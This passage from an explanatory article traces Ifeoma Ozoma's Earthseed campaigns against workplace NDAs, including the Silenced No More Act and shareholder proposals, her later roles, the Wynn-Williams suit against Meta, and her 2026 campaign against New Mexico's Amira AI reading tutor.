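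The proposals only asked for a report on risk, so a majority vote did not void any contract. These accounts include no policy change at Twitter or IBM, where the campaign had its two biggest wins. Salesforce, Microsoft, Twilio and Expensify changed their policies without holding any of the six votes. The threat of a public vote may have helped the campaign as much as winning one.

The clearest example is Salesforce, where Whistle Stop Capital filed a shareholder proposal asking the company to assess the risks of its concealment clauses. In spring 2022 Salesforce went further and agreed to give all its US employees protections similar to California's, so the shareholders withdrew the proposal. Open MIC's *Salesforce To Adopt ‘Silenced No More’ Protections For All U.S. Employees* quotes Ozoma calling it one of the largest expansions of these protections, because it covered people in states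 less likely to pass such a law. The agreement did not cover staff abroad. The coalition also counted mandatory arbitration, which sends disputes to a private process instead of a court, as concealment, but the announcement does not say that Salesforce dropped it.

### Minderoo and the foundations that wanted a study

Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, was one of the groups that formed the TEA Coalition, according to Floberg. Open MIC's Salesforce announcement lists the same three other members but has "Frontier Technology" in place of Minderoo. Minderoo had a technology programme of that name, so the two lists probably refer to the same member.

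Neither account describes Minderoo as a funder. As a foundation involved in the campaign, it may well have paid for some of the work, but no grant or amount is public.

Ozoma told Sun that she wrote a proposal seeking money for the shareholder work and showed it to a few foundations, presenting the work as something new that could become a model for other campaigns in tech. Some wanted a study first, but she would not spend a year on one. She did not name these foundations or any that gave money.

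Their caution was reasonable, since she herself thought such proposals usually failed. But waiting a year would have meant missing the 2022 meetings, just as the California law was taking effect. The campaign won majorities in three of six votes, which suggests she was right to go ahead.

### How much credit belongs to Earthseed

Earthseed deserves less credit for the law than for the shareholder campaign. Leyva and the lawyers' groups had the experience to write and pass the bill, and the committee's staff saw "no obvious rationale" for protecting only claims based on sex. Ozoma's biography for the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center describes her as "leading legislation" with Leyva, which is generous to her. Still, that gap had existed since 2018, and by breaking her NDA, Ozoma gave the sponsors a vivid reason to close it.

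Ozoma played a larger part in the shareholder campaign. She wrote the original proposal for the work and saw how the new law could strengthen the case to investors. But the coalition relied on partners who knew how to file and defend proposals, and some companies had their own reasons to change, since they already had to rewrite their California contracts and a single policy can be simpler. Google refused to engage with the coalition, according to Hinchliffe, but later made a commitment. Open MIC attributes the commitment to the shareholder action, which fits the timing, but Google could also have been simplifying its contracts.

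Shimizu Banks, Ozoma's former colleague at Pinterest, has accused Ozoma of cutting her out. Ozoma denies it, and the published accounts of the bill do not show whether she wanted Shimizu Banks left out. Equal Rights Advocates described both women's claims in February 2021 but quoted only Ozoma, and the Senate committee's April analysis discussed only Ozoma's case. The Root put both women on its list of influential African Americans and credited Earthseed with co-sponsoring the law. These accounts helped make Ozoma the public face of a reform that began with two people's complaints.

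### The objection to working with asset managers

Other activists were uneasy about the coalition's approach to Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, which manage other people's investments and hold large stakes in most big American companies. Ozoma told Sun that some people who respected her work would never sit down with Vanguard or BlackRock. Their reluctance is understandable, because these firms profit from the companies that activists want to change, and appealing to them means presenting discrimination as a threat to returns.

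Ozoma answered that large shareholders, not small ones, decide these votes. She thought little of the financial system and called the SEC "trash", but she thought activists had to use the existing rules while trying to change them. She saw a problem with working within a system to uphold it, but her aim was to change it.

The results support her on the practical point. Majorities of 65% and 69% against management's advice would have been hard to reach without some large investors, although the campaign's accounts do not show how the three big managers voted. But an argument based on cost is much weaker when misconduct is profitable or a government supports it. De Angelis raised this problem in 2026, asking about tech companies' work with the arms industry. In Ozoma and De Angelis, Ozoma agreed that activists would have little leverage over shareholders in countries whose governments backed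 the arms supplies, and suggested pressuring the companies from Ireland, where many have their international headquarters.

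## Ozoma's move to Kapor Center Advocacy and Earthseed's status in 2026

By January 2026, when Ozoma talked to De Angelis about the limits of shareholder pressure, she was director of technology policy at Kapor Center Advocacy. It is the advocacy arm of the Kapor Center, which works for racial equity in the tech industry.

### Posts at UCLA and Kapor

Before moving to Kapor Center Advocacy, Ozoma was director of tech accountability at the Center on Race and Digital Justice at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She held that post by December 2022, when CNN profiled her. Three months earlier, Omidyar Network had named her a Luminary and described Earthseed as a working firm, so she may have run the firm while holding the UCLA post.

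The date of her move to Kapor is uncertain. Kapor Center's staff biography is undated, and the January 2026 interview shows only that she had the job by then. The biography lists The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom, a video game Nintendo released in May 2023, among her pastimes, so it was probably written or revised after that. She may have started between mid-2023 and the end of 2025, but this evidence doesn't establish it. The biography doesn't mention UCLA, so it doesn't show when she left the university.

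At Kapor, she works on tech accountability, public policy and legislation, much the same subjects as Earthseed's. She also remains a public face of NDA reform. The documentary *My NDA*, shown at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026, follows her and two other people who challenged NDAs.

### Whether Earthseed still exists

According to the Kapor biography, Ozoma "was the Founder of Earthseed" before she joined. The past tense is the main published sign that the firm has ended, but she will always be its founder, so the phrase could mean that Earthseed closed, that she stopped running it, or only that she changed jobs. When De Angelis raised the firm's founding in January 2026, Ozoma talked about Butler and did not mention a closure.

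No closure notice or lapsed registration has been found, so Earthseed's formal status is undocumented, though a state business register might show it. In practice the firm is probably inactive, since the last campaign that published accounts link to it dates from 2022 and the only person they name at the firm now works elsewhere.

### The handbook's upkeep

The Tech Worker Handbook was still online in June 2026, with a welcome text that Ozoma signs as Earthseed's founder. She calls the handbook "a living document" and invites tech workers and support groups to contribute by email. But the home page gives no revision date and does not name a current maintainer.

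The age of the text matters most for the legal guide. The handbook came out just before the Silenced No More Act became law. Five months later, a federal law, the Ending Forced Arbitration Act, gave people with sexual harassment claims the right to go to court even if they had agreed to arbitration. If nobody has revised the guide since the launch, it predates both laws, and a worker relying on it could underestimate their rights. The open licence allows any group to publish an updated version.

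### Ozoma's assessment in January 2026

De Angelis asked why speaking out had become harder even though the law had improved. Ozoma replied, "It's all of it," and first pointed to gaps in the law. California, Washington and several other states protect workers who disclose harassment or discrimination, but no federal law protects them to the same extent, and tech companies hire all over the world. She said that outside the states with protections, "you are totally left on your own".

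That is slightly too pessimistic, because companies such as Salesforce and Alphabet had extended similar protections beyond those states. But a company can withdraw a policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Kapor's biography, by contrast, overstates the TEA Coalition's reach. It credits the coalition with expanding California's protections "globally" and lists Salesforce among the results, though the Salesforce agreement did not cover staff abroad.

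Ozoma also thought federal enforcement had weakened. She said the Trump administration had fired many of the lawyers at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination complaints, and at other labour agencies. In her view, an agency receiving a worker's federal complaint was now "just as likely" to side with the employer. She gave no figures for this. The damage would be greatest in states without a strong agency of their own. Workers in California can still complain to the state, as Ozoma did in 2020.

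Tech companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of people, and Ozoma and De Angelis discuss how this can hide retaliation. Ozoma had "no doubt" that many of those who lost their jobs had spoken up at some point and that their employers had simply added them to the list. The only evidence she offered was the scale of the layoffs. Her suspicion is plausible because a mass layoff gives an employer a neutral explanation for each dismissal, but this also makes retaliation hard to prove in any one case. The harm of dismissal is clearer, because many American workers get health insurance through their jobs.

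The last risk was retaliation by the government. Ozoma said the administration had targeted green card holders and threatened to revoke citizens' passports, and she suspected that the public never heard about most cases because those affected had no access to the media. Her examples don't involve complaints against employers, but they matter most to tech workers from abroad, who may fear losing their right to stay in the country as well as their jobs. Ozoma concluded that advocates had to be "careful not to ask people to martyr themselves", a position the handbook had already taken in 2021.

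She also worried about the people who label data for AI systems in Kenya or Bangladesh. She argued that they have little chance of being heard if companies can silence white-collar staff in the United States, who have the most money and the best access to lawyers. Labellers are also hard to organise. An AI company may spread the work among ten agencies and employ none of the workers directly, and its engineers may have no way to contact them.

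Earthseed's two campaigns mainly dealt with contracts between companies and their own staff, so they offer little to a labeller hired by an outside agency in Nairobi. Ozoma looked to journalists to tell those workers' stories and urged activists to use whatever pressure worked locally, such as a strike in France or an environmental campaign in Germany.

### Pressure on the shareholder route

Ozoma doubted that investor pressure could stop conduct a government backed. By January 2026, the shareholder process was also under threat for more ordinary subjects. Behar (2025), in *Turning public companies into private companies*, describes a plan by SEC chair Paul Atkins to reduce what companies have to disclose, "de-politicize" shareholder meetings, and curb securities lawsuits. Shareholder meetings would focus on electing directors and "significant corporate matters".

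Each part could affect the methods that helped Ozoma:

- **Disclosure:** A regulator that wants companies to disclose less is a poor ally for investors who ask for reports on concealment clauses, as the TEA Coalition did.
- **Meetings:** An SEC that considered workplace secrecy a political subject might let companies leave such proposals off the ballot, which it refused to do for Apple in 2021.
- **Lawsuits:** New limits might discourage suits like the one Pinterest's shareholders brought, depending on how the SEC wrote them.

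Behar runs As You Sow, a shareholder advocacy nonprofit, so he has a stake in the outcome. His article is an opinion piece about a plan and does not show that the SEC had adopted any of these changes. But the plan does support Ozoma's general pessimism. Companies could still agree in private talks to change their contracts, as Expensify and Twilio did, but investors would have less leverage if companies no longer feared a public vote.

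### Sarah Wynn-Williams's suit against Meta

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 shows how much an old severance agreement can still restrict a former employee. Sarah Wynn-Williams, director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta) until 2017, published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. It describes sexual harassment and other misconduct at the company. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting the book or criticising the company. By the time she sued, the order had restricted her speech for more than 15 months, according to PPC Land.

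Her *Complaint* (2026) makes several arguments:

- The Ending Forced Arbitration Act invalidates the arbitration clause.
- She signed the severance agreement under duress, and it violates California public policy.
- The arbitrator's order restrains her speech in advance, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Meta's conduct breaks California's laws on unfair competition and civil wrongs.

Wynn-Williams wants the court to cancel the order and declare both the arbitration and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable, according to her lawyers' statement, *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026).

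In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta called the book "divorced from reality" and said an arbitrator had already ruled that it breached an agreement for which she accepted a large payment. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts the payment at $780,000. According to the lawsuit, Meta wants $50,000 for each breach, so 16 breaches would cost her more than she received. Ozoma had feared this kind of claim from Pinterest.

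*A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) presents the case as a test of the nondisclosure rules that followed #MeToo, but the case is at best an indirect test of the California act Earthseed sponsored. Wynn-Williams signed her agreement in 2017, before even California's 2018 laws. The federal arbitration law is more useful to her because it covers disputes that arise after March 2022, even under older contracts. The court may still have to decide whether a fight over a disparaging book counts as a sexual harassment dispute. Her lawyers could cite Earthseed's act as evidence of California's public policy, but none of the arguments above depends on it.

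Even if her agreement had been newer, the California act would have covered her account of harassment but probably not her allegations about Facebook's dealings with the Chinese government.

The suit is more relevant to the shareholder campaign, which relied heavily on companies' promises. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026) cites Meta's public commitments not to enforce non-disparagement agreements or force sexual harassment claims into arbitration. If the court gives those commitments no weight, workers elsewhere will have reason to ask whether their own employers' promises are binding. A promise written into a contract would be safer than a public statement. Coverage of the case does not report a ruling.

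A different case against Meta does invoke a Silenced No More Act, that of Washington State. Stonelake, a former employee, accused the company of sex discrimination and harassment and brought a retaliation claim under the Washington law. Judge Barbara Rothstein, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, allowed part of the suit to continue. The case shows that workers have begun to use these state laws against large tech companies, which is some encouragement for Ozoma's approach.

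### The campaign against an AI reading tutor

In 2026, Ozoma ran her own local campaign against Amira, an AI reading system. Starting in the 2025–26 school year, New Mexico required public schools to use Amira, which has a cartoon avatar, to test and tutor children from kindergarten to second grade, according to Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026). The system records children as they read aloud. Ozoma, who lives in Santa Fe, set up a website to help families opt out, searched public records and called for a complete ban. The Maybe's *Meet the Mom Winning Against AI in Schools w/ Ifeoma Ozoma*, a podcast from September, credits her with getting 15 school districts to opt out in six weeks. That figure is the podcast's own, and she was not the only critic. The Los Alamos superintendent asked the state to pause the requirement, and 35 state lawmakers raised concerns, according to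 Willis (2026), in *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers as questions over reading software*. The state then let districts apply to opt out. Santa Fe paused its use of Amira, according to Robbins (2026), in *APS keeps AI reading tool as Santa Fe pauses over privacy fears*, while Albuquerque kept it but cut back on recordings, according to KUNM's *THURS* (2026). The campaign used Earthseed's practical method of targeting a specific rule and giving the people affected a free resource, but Ozoma said she was acting as "a parent and a taxpayer", and none of these accounts connects the campaign to the firm. Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, argues that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading in a state that has been under a court order since 2018 to improve results for its most underserved students.
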